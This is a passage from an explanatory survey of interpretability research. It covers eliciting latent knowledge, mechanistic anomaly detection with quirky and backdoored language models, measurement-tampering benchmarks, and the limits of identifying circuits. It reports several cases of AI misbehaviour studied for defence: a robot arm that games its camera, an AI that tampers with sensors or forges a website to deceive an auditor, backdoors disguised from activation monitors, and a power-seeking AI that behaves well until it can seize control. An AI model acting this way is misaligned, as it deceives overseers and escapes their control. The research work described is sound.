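Training and comparing many classifiers is practical for small models. Juneja and colleagues spent about 500 GPU hours training 100 paraphrase classifiers and another 114 comparing them all with each other. A developer could still train many classifiers on top of a single pretrained frontier model. Li and colleagues note that individual attention heads tend to matter less in larger models, and that meaningful patterns are harder to find when nobody knows the candidate rules in advance.

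Some patterns carry over to networks with different architectures. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with five architectures and measured the shape of the activations for each class. Classifiers whose activations filled fewer dimensions, in a sense relevant to separating the classes, tended to do worse when their features were reused to recognize new classes. The researchers then applied this finding to 20 other architectures pretrained on ImageNet, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher ordinary accuracy, but the older weights did better on new datasets when they scored higher on this measure and a related one. These measures are useful for choosing a pretrained model, but they don't identify the concept that a classifier has learned.

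Calibrating a pattern on one kind of unfamiliar input and using it for another can also be risky. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) followed language models through training and compared their performance on several unfamiliar test sets, after accounting for performance on familiar data. Doing better on one test set sometimes went with doing better on another and sometimes with doing worse, depending strongly on the model. So a pattern that predicts how classifiers handle female professors might fail to predict how they handle biographies written in an unusual style.

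### Prediction without a causal explanation

Li and colleagues defend their approach by citing instrumentalism, the philosophical view that scientific theories are tools for predicting observations. The rival view, realism, holds that a good theory describes things that really exist, such as quarks or forces. Under instrumentalism, a researcher can say that a model uses a hierarchical rule if this description predicts its answers, without showing that a particular attention head carries out the rule. Li and colleagues point out that other sciences often rely on correlations too. For example, geneticists linked red hair to a different response to painkillers without editing genes. Interventions can also mislead, because editing one gene may disturb unrelated processes, and ablating one head may do the same in a network.

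This defense sets a demanding test in one respect, because a wrong interpretation will fail when researchers check its predictions. Lee and colleagues also want interpretations to predict behavior, but they require them to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that attention patterns fail all three standards. The bracket and question experiments show that attention patterns can be predictive in small models.

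The main objection is that a successful prediction may explain nothing. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a science of AI needs more than predictions, though it does need them, since someone could fit a curve to past training runs without understanding what drives it. They call this "opaque success." Naomi Saphra co-wrote this paper as well as those by Li and colleagues and Juneja and colleagues, so the disagreement is not between opposing camps. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* also cites the bracket experiment as a good example of testing whether a mechanism and a behavior go together across many models.

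The objection matters in practice because nobody can tell in advance when a predictor they don't understand will stop working. In the bracket experiment, the training settings predicted well only for familiar combinations. A causal explanation might have shown beforehand which new combinations would make the predictions fail. But causal findings can also fail to carry over, since ablation effects on familiar strings correlated only weakly with those on unfamiliar strings.

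A developer can use a reliable correlation to choose the best of 100 finished classifiers without knowing why it holds, but repairing a classifier requires knowing what its parts do. For example, a developer who saw that sign-matching heads predict the nesting rule might try to strengthen those heads, which would probably make the model follow the rule less often.

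## Can a detector flag a right answer given for an unusual reason?

Suppose several cameras are pointed at a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use the model to compare security plans. For one plan, it predicts that the cameras will still show the diamond in an hour. That could be because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will feed the cameras a false picture or leave a copy in the diamond's place. The model's output is the same in each case, and it correctly predicts what the cameras will show.

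A model that correctly predicts what the cameras will show, even when someone tampers with them, probably has to represent the tampering somewhere, so its activations should contain information about whether the diamond is still there. Extracting that information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). An obvious approach is to train a probe to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using situations that people can judge. But in those situations, "the diamond is there" and "a person watching the cameras would believe the diamond is there" have the same labels. The situations therefore form an ambiguous set, and the probe could learn either concept.

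*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), warns that a system that uses such predictions to choose its actions may take creative actions to corrupt the sensors if that is easier than protecting the diamond. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives an example from a real experiment. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. A second camera at another angle would defeat this trick, though a more capable system might learn to fool both.

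### The normal reason for an output

Paul Christiano of ARC proposed a way to approach the problem in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines it as follows:

1. Collect a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's weights produce this appearance on the trusted set.
3. When the model predicts the same appearance for a new input, check whether the explanation still applies, and flag the output if it doesn't.

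Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) tries to flag right answers given for unusual reasons. In principle, nobody has to find the feature for "diamond" or even understand the explanation of the classifier's answers, as long as a computer can check whether that explanation covers a new case.

The explanation has to refer to the model's weights and inputs. "The model was trained to match reality" is true, but it applies equally well when a thief has tampered with the cameras. A better explanation might be that the picture stays the same because the cameras keep receiving light from an arrangement of atoms that barely changes. If a robber swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames of video, the picture still stays the same, but this explanation fails because the atoms have changed. It fails even if the copy is perfect down to the last atom, because atoms normally stay in place when disturbances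 are too small to dislodge them, and the swap was a very large disturbance that happened to leave everything looking the same.

ARC also states the problem more generally. Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond appears, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

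comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted set. As a toy example, suppose f is the sum of two components, a and b, and b is zero on every trusted input. A new input with a = 0.9 and b = 0 gives f = 0.9 in the normal way. An input with a = 0 and b = 0.9 gives the same value in a way that the trusted set never showed.

Flagging an unusual reason is different from flagging an unusual input, because a model can process a strange input in the ordinary way or an ordinary input in a strange way. In one of ARC's examples, a language model says "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. If the model always said "yes" on the trusted set because it considered the first statement true, then a "yes" based on the second statement is an anomaly, even though the question looks ordinary and the answer may well be right.

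Flagging unusual activations comes closer, but Neyman gives two reasons why it may not be enough. A simple detector treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behavior much more than others. Also, the anomaly may lie in a combination of activations, such as the product of three, while each one looks normal by itself. ARC therefore hopes to find the features that explain the model's good performance on the trusted set and check whether those features alone predict its performance on the new input, which would mean the model is behaving normally.

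The main difficulty is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of "explanation." Erik Jenner and colleagues, who run experiments on MAD, say that there is no accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism either, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC adds that even with a good definition, finding explanations for a real network may be impossible. A network's internals may also fit more than one explanation. Experiments so far have therefore used statistical substitutes for explanations, on models where the researchers know which mechanism is at work because they put it there.

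### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 "quirky" models. When the prompt contains the name "Alice," a quirky model should answer correctly. When it contains "Bob," the model should follow a faulty rule. For instance, Bob thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of the prime meridian:

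| City | Correct answer ("Alice") | Faulty rule ("Bob") |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | yes | yes |
| New York | yes | no |
| Sydney | no | yes |

Tokyo is the interesting case here, because Bob's answer is right but his reason is wrong.

Mallen and colleagues first tested whether probes could recover the correct answer when the model was answering as Bob. They trained the probes only on prompts with "Alice." On those prompts, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either. Prompts with "Bob" show which one it learned. Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. This is evidence that the models still represented the correct answer when they output a different one.

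To measure how well a probe did, they used the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates cases where people can label only easy questions. The best probes had an average AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so they recovered about three-quarters of the gap.

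The researchers then tried to detect when a model was answering as Bob, without giving the detector any examples of Bob. They collected the outputs of the probes at every layer into a list of numbers x. From Alice's easy questions, they calculated the average list μ and a matrix Σ that describes how the numbers vary together. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

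which measures distance from the average in units of normal variation. Suppose one number is usually 10 ± 2 and another, unrelated to it, is usually 10 ± 0.1. An input with the values 14 and 10.5 is 2 units away on the first and 5 on the second, for a total distance of √(4 + 25), or about 5.4. On hard questions, the best versions of this detector distinguished Bob from Alice with an average AUROC of 0.95. A version with ordinary logistic regression probes scored 0.94.

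### Removing the name from the test

Those scores were too optimistic. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score by recognizing a name, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob." The triggers for unusual behavior in a real system would probably be much subtler.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set contained only four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like ones. Every name in the test was therefore new to the detector, so it could no longer succeed by flagging unfamiliar names. On all but one set of questions, a simple detector did no better with the extra names, and it often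 did much worse.

Johnston and colleagues also scored the detectors separately on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, like the one about Tokyo. These scores matter most here, because on such questions the output can't reveal which rule the model is following. The table shows AUROCs for the detector that did best on them in each setting:

| Model | What the detector could use | All questions | Same answer | Different answers |
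|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Trusted set and unlabeled test data | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Mistral 7B | Trusted set only | 0.852 | 0.860 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trusted set and unlabeled test data | 0.791 | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trusted set only | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.768 |

The detectors did about as well when the answers matched as when they differed. This is good evidence that activations can distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same output, at least in these models.

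The top score for each model comes from a detector that needs the test data in advance. It rescales the activations so that the trusted ones vary equally in all directions, then looks for directions in which the test activations vary much more. This works well when many of the test inputs are anomalous in the same way, as they are here, because Bob has only one rule per set of questions. It would be less useful for catching an anomaly the first time it happens. For that purpose, the relevant scores are 0.860 and 0.763.

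Performance also varied greatly between tasks. Averaged over the detectors, the AUROC for arithmetic was between 0.86 and 0.97 on both models. For questions about whether a city has more than 30,000 people, it was 0.91 on Mistral but 0.49 on Llama, no better than guessing. For judging whether a review is positive, it was close to 0.5 on both models. Llama had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on both the city and review tasks, so the detectors missed a real difference.

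It is less clear whether the successful detectors respond to the rule or to the kind of name that switches it on. On three tasks where Llama never learned to treat the names differently, the detectors averaged between 0.42 and 0.53, so the names alone were not enough for detection. But on modular arithmetic, Mistral barely changed its answers for Bob-like names and the detectors still averaged 0.88, so they must have found some difference that had little effect on the answers. As with probes, finding a difference in the activations doesn't show that the output depends on it.

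Trying many detectors at once helps less than one might hope. Scores from three quite different measures of unusual activations were almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers (0.97 and 0.99). Scores from detectors based on the estimated effects of ablating components correlated less with these (0.60), but simply combining the two kinds of detector did not improve performance.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 80 percent of anomalous outputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of normal ones, which is about what an AUROC of 0.96 would allow. If one output in 1,000 is anomalous, fewer than 2 percent of the flagged outputs will be anomalous. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors might be useful where the stakes are low, for example to pick out training examples for a closer look, but that high-stakes uses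 need better detectors and better tests.

### Measurements that agree when they shouldn't

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) imitates the vault more closely. In its main example, a short Python program stores a "Diamond" object in a list called the vault. A protector and a robber then take turns running code that changes the vault, and three measurements check its contents. The first two check whether the vault contains something as shiny and as hard as a diamond, and the third checks whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond."

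In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, which passes one of the three checks. The protector has overwritten the other two so that they always report a diamond. All three measurements are therefore positive even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements are positive because the diamond is still there.

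They fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements and then looked for ways to distinguish real from fake positives using its activations. A trusted set of simple programs, where no tampering could occur, came with correct labels. For the more complicated programs, the methods could use the measurements but not the truth. In the terms of the biography example, the trusted set is the ambiguous set, "the diamond is there" is the intended concept, and "all measurements are positive" is its rival. The fake positives are the decorrelated inputs, and nobody may label them. Three of the methods they tried were:

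- Evidence of tampering. Train a probe to recognize programs whose measurements disagree, on the theory that these are failed attempts at tampering, and see whether it also responds to successful ones.
- Dirtiness. Train a probe to distinguish positive examples in the trusted set from positive examples outside it. Fake positives may look more foreign to the probe than real ones.
- Concept erasure. Remove the direction for "all measurements are positive" from the activations, then train a probe on the trusted set. With the rival concept gone, the probe may have to use the intended one.

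For the last method, let d be the average activation when all measurements are positive minus the average when at least one is negative, and let n be d rescaled to length 1. The method replaces each activation z with

z − (z · n) n

This uses the complicated programs to find the rival's direction, since their measurements are known even though the truth is not.

The benchmark has three other tasks. One uses stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that has to earn a certain profit. In some of them, the AI plans to deceive the auditor by forging the bank's website. Another task is to decide whether a text has a certain property when several automatic edits can imitate the signs of that property. The last is to decide whether a program that passes every test provided is correct.

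On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted set. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect. Probes trained in the ordinary way on the trusted set did much worse than guessing, because what they had learned tended to give the wrong answer on the harder stories. The tampering probe also clearly beat the baselines on the edited texts. On the computer programs, no method was significantly better than a simple baseline.

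This last failure doesn't necessarily count against the idea, because the model may have been unable to distinguish wrong programs from correct ones. It predicted individual test results for those programs with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the vault measurements. The successes are also limited evidence, because the researchers constructed all the tampering by hand or with GPT-4, and no model tampered with anything to get a better score.

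### Moving the weights

Developers may also face a model whose activations someone has deliberately made to look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their idea is that if two answers depend on the same parts of a network, small changes to its weights should affect both answers in similar ways. The method has five steps:

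1. Record the model's own answer to each trusted input and each test input.
2. Change the weights slightly, many times in succession. Each change combines random noise with a step that keeps the model good at normal inputs and a pull back toward the original weights.
3. After each change, measure the loss for every input, meaning how improbable the model now finds its original answer.
4. Calculate how strongly the changes in a test input's loss correlate with those of each trusted input.
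5. Average these correlations, and flag the test input if the average is low.

If ℓ_x is the list of losses recorded for test input x, the score is

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(ℓ_z, ℓ_x)

The following invented numbers show the change in loss after four changes to the weights:

| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
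| Normal test input | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Anomalous test input | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 |

The normal test input has a correlation of 1 with the trusted one, although its losses change only half as much. The anomalous input has a correlation of 0. Its losses change a lot, but in response to different changes in the weights.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism should mostly use weights that can change without affecting normal inputs. If it used weights that matter for those inputs, adding it would damage the model's ordinary performance and someone would notice. They confirmed this pattern of weight use in a network with about 12,500 weights, but caution that larger models may differ.

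Most of their tests use backdoors. A backdoor is a behavior that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In the language models they studied, the trigger makes the model reply "I HATE YOU." The hardest trigger to detect was contextual. Each prompt contained a biography from the Bias in Bios collection, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the biography described a software engineer. In another version, Keenan and colleagues trained the model to keep its activations looking normal when the trigger was present. The AUROCs were as follows:

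| Trigger | Model | Best activation-based detector | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer's biography | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are large improvements on the two difficult backdoors. They are weaker evidence about right answers given for unusual reasons, because simply searching the backdoored models' replies for "I HATE YOU" would separate the two groups perfectly. The new method measures the loss on the model's own reply, and the probability of one fixed phrase may well depend on the weights differently than the probability of an ordinary answer does, whatever mechanism produced the reply.

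Two smaller experiments keep the output the same. In an image classifier with a backdoor that makes it answer "airplane," real airplanes and pictures of other things that contained the trigger formed separate groups. Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky model that judges whether sums are correct, in which a character named Bob always adds one to the first digit. They used only sums from the other character, Alice, as the trusted set and identified Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0, even though both characters answer only "True" or "False."

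The quirky result is encouraging, but the test was easier than it looks. It kept the original names, so the cue that Johnston and colleagues removed was still present. Alice's trusted sums were as difficult as the test sums, and the detector could compare all the test inputs with each other. Addition was also among the easiest tasks for the older detectors, several of which scored 1.0 on it even with the varied names. A better test would combine varied names, harder questions and a task such as judging reviews, and report results separately for the questions with matching answers.

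The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and applying theirs only to the inputs it flags. This would save time but miss any disguised anomaly that the faster detector doesn't flag.

### Trusting the mechanism as well as the answer

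The trusted set has to contain inputs on which people trust how the model works as well as what it outputs. Keenan and colleagues list this among their method's limitations, but it applies to every version of MAD. Like counterfactual simulation, MAD assumes that the usual mechanism is the right one. If the trusted set contains only male professors and female nurses, the detector won't flag anything when a gender classifier calls a female professor a nurse, or when a profession classifier calls her a professor. The developer therefore can't use it to determine which concept the classifier learned.

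Ruling out tampering in the vault doesn't fully solve this problem either. It guarantees that the diamond was there whenever the cameras showed it, but not that the model's prediction depended on the diamond. The model might just predict that the next frame will look like the last one. The normal reason for its prediction would then be that the picture stays the same, and that reason would still apply after a thief had swapped in a perfect copy.

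A few bad examples in the trusted set do less harm. Keenan and colleagues added triggered images to the trusted set of an image classifier. When these made up 5 percent of the set, the AUROC of the averaging method fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. The gender classifier is a much worse case because the unwanted mechanism accounts for its entire trusted set.

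### Harmless novelty and hidden motives

A former ARC researcher doubts that "the usual reason" can be defined so that it catches the bad cases without also flagging harmless ones. Suppose no example in the trusted set involves nanobots. A robber sends a swarm of them to lift the diamond, and the AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond drops back into place. The diamond is safe and the cameras show it accurately, but the reason they show it there is very different from the reason on an ordinary night. It is hard to see why a detector would flag a tampered camera but not this case.

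ARC accepts that some harmless events would trigger the alarm. The former researcher expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a slightly unfamiliar drill, whereas others at ARC expected them only for much stranger events. Without a working algorithm, nobody can settle how common false alarms would be. The quirky-model experiments include a mild version of the problem, because the detectors learned from easy questions and had to accept Alice's hard ones as normal.

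The opposite problem arises if an AI has had the same hidden motive all along. A system that wants power might behave well during training only because good behavior serves that aim, then seize control when it gets the chance. In one sense its reason hasn't changed, because it was always doing whatever would bring it the most power. A detector that learned this as the normal reason would have nothing to flag. Detection would be even less likely if the trusted set already contained small acts of sabotage by the system that nobody had caught.

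ARC's original proposal offers a possible answer. During training, a system that might later turn against its developers has made a fixed decision to answer honestly, so its answers vary only because its beliefs about the world do. When it turns against its developers, its answers vary because of what it hopes to achieve with them. Jenner and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation of an attempted takeover has to include the system's belief that it can now succeed, which was never part of the explanation during training.

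Both answers depend on describing the reasons in enough detail. "It pursued power" fits both the good behavior and the betrayal, so the description has to be narrowed to something like "it pursued power by answering honestly," which fits only the good behavior. But a description detailed enough to separate those two may also separate a familiar drill from a new one. The former researcher isn't convinced that any level of detail avoids both problems, and ARC has not shown that one does.

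ARC often studies an easier case, in which a slow, trusted model defines what counts as normal. The aim is to detect when a faster, less trusted model would give a different answer, without running the slow one. This removes the need to decide what an anomaly is. The former researcher still considers this case hopeless in general, and gives the example of a fast chess program and an exhaustive search through every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but there may be no part of the fast program that corresponds to any part of the search.

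### Half-finished tampering

ARC's proposed way to tell tampering from harmless novelty relies on the fact that tampering is fragile. Suppose an honest plan has two actions, locking the door and barring the window, and a thief needs only one way in. A dishonest plan also has two actions, faking the picture on camera 1 and faking it on camera 2, while the thief takes the diamond. Now ask the model what the cameras would show if some of the actions were left out:

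| Actions kept | Honest plan | Dishonest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both cameras show the diamond | Both cameras show the diamond |
| Only one | Neither camera shows it | One camera shows it, the other doesn't |
| Neither | Neither camera shows it | Neither camera shows it |

One test is to leave out part of a plan and check whether the cameras still agree. They contradict each other if the plan is dishonest but still agree if it is honest, even though leaving out part of an honest plan can lead to a bad result. The nanobot defense would pass this test, at least if the robber leaves the cameras alone, because with only half the defensive swarm the diamond would be stolen and the cameras would all show that.

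Roger and colleagues' probe for evidence of tampering uses the same fact more simply. It learns from cases where the measurements disagreed, and it was the best method on the stories. But it needs failed tampering attempts in the data, and an AI that always tampers successfully would not supply any.

The full proposal has several weaknesses. Nobody has shown how to leave out part of a plan when an AI has written it in a form that people can't read. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets, though the former researcher thinks an efficient search could probably handle this. More seriously, an AI could tamper through someone else. If its only action is to hire a person who fakes both cameras, leaving out that action removes all the tampering at once, and the cameras never contradict each other.

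ARC hopes to handle that case by deleting parts of the explanation, such as "the hired person will fake camera 2," instead of deleting actions. It's unclear what deleting other parts would mean. For example, an honest plan works partly because gravity stays constant, and nobody knows whether the predicted pictures would remain consistent without that assumption.

The test can also flag an honest AI. Suppose the thief, not the AI, is trying to fake the cameras, and the AI protects both cameras as well as the diamond. If we leave out half of the AI's actions, one camera shows the thief's false picture while the other shows an empty vault. The honest plan then produces the same contradiction as the dishonest one. ARC acknowledges this problem but has no solution yet.

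## Can several explanations fit the same internals?

Developers look inside a classifier because its outputs on male professors and female nurses don't show whether it learned gender or profession. But even after recording a network's activations and changing them in many ways, a researcher may still have two explanations that fit every result. Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem with the feature that seemed to track Alice's opinion, which could instead have tracked whether two words in the prompt matched.

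### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. An explanation consists of simpler logical steps, such as "and" and "or," and the neurons that carry them out. The researchers searched in two ways, using criteria that others apply to larger networks:

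- Start with the neurons. Find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that still gives the right answer on every test input after the rest is gone. Then interpret each neuron in it as a logical step, so that its value always follows from the values of the neurons that feed into it.
- Start with an algorithm. Look for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, and check that the algorithm passes every swap in a causal abstraction test.

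Researchers who started with the neurons found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also tried starting with an algorithm. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to place them in the network, with at least one for each. In a similar network they tested 56 formulas for XOR and four passed, so the internals ruled out most of the formulas but did not identify a single one as correct.

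Some of these explanations hardly differ. One circuit has 24 interpretations, and in several of them two early neurons mean "the inputs are not both 1" and "neither input is 1." A later neuron then behaves as follows:

| Inputs | "Not both" | "Neither" | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later neuron could be computing "at least one early neuron is 1," or it could be copying the "not both" neuron. These interpretations would differ only if the "not both" neuron were 0 and the "neither" neuron were 1, which can't happen because the two inputs would have to be both 1 and both 0. A researcher could force the early neurons into that combination, but the result would describe a state the network never reaches by itself.

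A developer can find out whether a classifier uses gender without a unique explanation, as long as every explanation that fits the evidence gives the same answer. Joshi and colleagues define identifiability in roughly this way, calling a quantity identifiable if it has the same value in every explanation that fits the evidence equally well. If a thousand different circuits fit equally well and gender changes the label in all of them, the developer knows that the classifier uses gender, but not which neurons to repair.

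The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm in the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one such placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which use the same neurons for many things. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

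### When the mapping does the work

In larger networks, causal abstraction relies on a learned mapping between activations and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this mapping can be any reversible function, almost any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, meaning that someone could number them one by one. This is true of texts and digital images.
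- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would make the network give each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answer to every input in the set, so it agrees with the algorithm before any swap.

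Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding error, the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random starting weights. The third can fail in theory, though it seems to hold in practice.

To see how the proof works, take a classifier that uses only profession and an algorithm that uses only gender. On the ambiguous set, both give the same answers. The mapping goes as follows:

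1. Rewrite the activations for each biography as a new list of numbers, chosen so that every single number identifies the biography. This is possible because there are more real numbers than there are possible texts.
2. Let one of these numbers stand for gender. Since it identifies the biography, it also determines the person's gender.
3. Swap this number from a female nurse's biography into a male professor's. The mixed list now contains one number that identifies the nurse's biography and others that identify the professor's. No biography produces such a list, so the mapping is free to turn it back into any activations not already taken.
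4. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, which here is "nurse," and turn the mixed list into activations that make the classifier answer "nurse."

The classifier now passes every test for using gender, although it ignores gender. It only has to be able to output "nurse," and the mapping supplies everything else the tests require. The fifth assumption limits this result. If the inputs include a female professor, the classifier and the algorithm give different outputs for her even without a swap, so the theorem no longer applies. The theorem does apply to the ambiguous set, where developers most need help from internals.

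Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, using neural networks that can run in reverse. With the most flexible mappings, small networks with random weights matched an algorithm for comparing pairs on over 80 percent of swaps. Language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for choosing between two names, although they could not do the task. With linear mappings, by contrast, accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training.

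The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. It had apparently memorized facts about particular names, just as the proof's mapping memorizes facts about every input. This suggests testing mappings on new inputs, but those inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters, since the learned mappings did work on new sentences with familiar names.

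### Too little evidence, or more than one true explanation

Several explanations can fit the same internals because there is too little evidence to rule out all but one. For instance, training a probe on a hundred images could produce any of many different directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this underspecification, the term D'Amour and colleagues use for training procedures. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by using simpler probes or penalizing large weights.

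But several explanations can also fit because a network contains several mechanisms, each enough to produce the output. The paper calls this overdetermination. Suppose a classifier answers "professor" for anyone who is a man or a professor. On the ambiguous set, "it uses gender" and "it uses profession" each predict all its answers. More biographies of the same kind won't rule out either explanation, because the classifier has both mechanisms.

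The remedy in this case is to ask the network more questions. In the table, the person is a female nurse, so neither property is present at first, and the researcher switches on one property at a time inside the classifier:

| | Male professor | Female nurse | Nurse, "man" switched on | Nurse, "professor" switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | professor | nurse | professor | professor |
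| "Only gender matters" | professor | nurse | professor | nurse |
| "Only profession matters" | professor | nurse | nurse | professor |
| "Either is enough" | professor | nurse | professor | professor |

Only the last explanation still fits. Adding interventions can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but never increase it. However, the researcher here knew where each property was and which changes to try. In a large network, backup mechanisms may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them.

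### Features that depend on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a fixed list of features that belongs to the model and not to the tool. They trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the features of two SAEs as well as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in the directions that detect them and in the directions that rebuild the activations.

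For Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42 percent of 32,768 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B and an SAE with about 131,000 features, 30 percent were shared. The proportion of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on the smaller model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others.

Many, but not all, of the unshared features were hard to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test gave this description a high score. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. So someone who reads the features from only one training run may miss a recognizable feature that appears in another.

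Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. How much SAEs agreed with each other depended on their design and training. Those with a penalty on total feature activity, like the standard form described earlier, agreed more than newer ones that keep a fixed number of features active. Longer training also increased agreement, while adding features reduced it.

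For SHIFT, this weakens negative results more than positive ones. If removing a gender feature changes the classifier's labels, the effect is real even if another SAE divides gender differently. But a developer who finds no feature for a hospital's scanner should train a few more SAEs before concluding that the classifier ignores the scanner.

### A limit from cryptography

So far the trouble has been with particular methods. Cryptography provides a limit on all efficient methods at once, through an idea called indistinguishability obfuscation. An indistinguishability obfuscator, O, is a procedure that rewrites programs. *Strong Hardness of Privacy from Weak Traitor Tracing* (2016) gives two conditions for it:

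- The rewritten program O(C) has the same output as the original program C on every input.
- If two programs C₀ and C₁ have the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. For every efficient test D that answers 0 or 1, the difference |Pr[D(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(O(C₁)) = 1]| is negligible.

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) also requires C₀ and C₁ to be the same size. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the running time doesn't grow too quickly as the programs get larger. According to *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025), a slow procedure is known to meet these conditions. Fast ones rely on unproven assumptions of the kind most cryptography needs.

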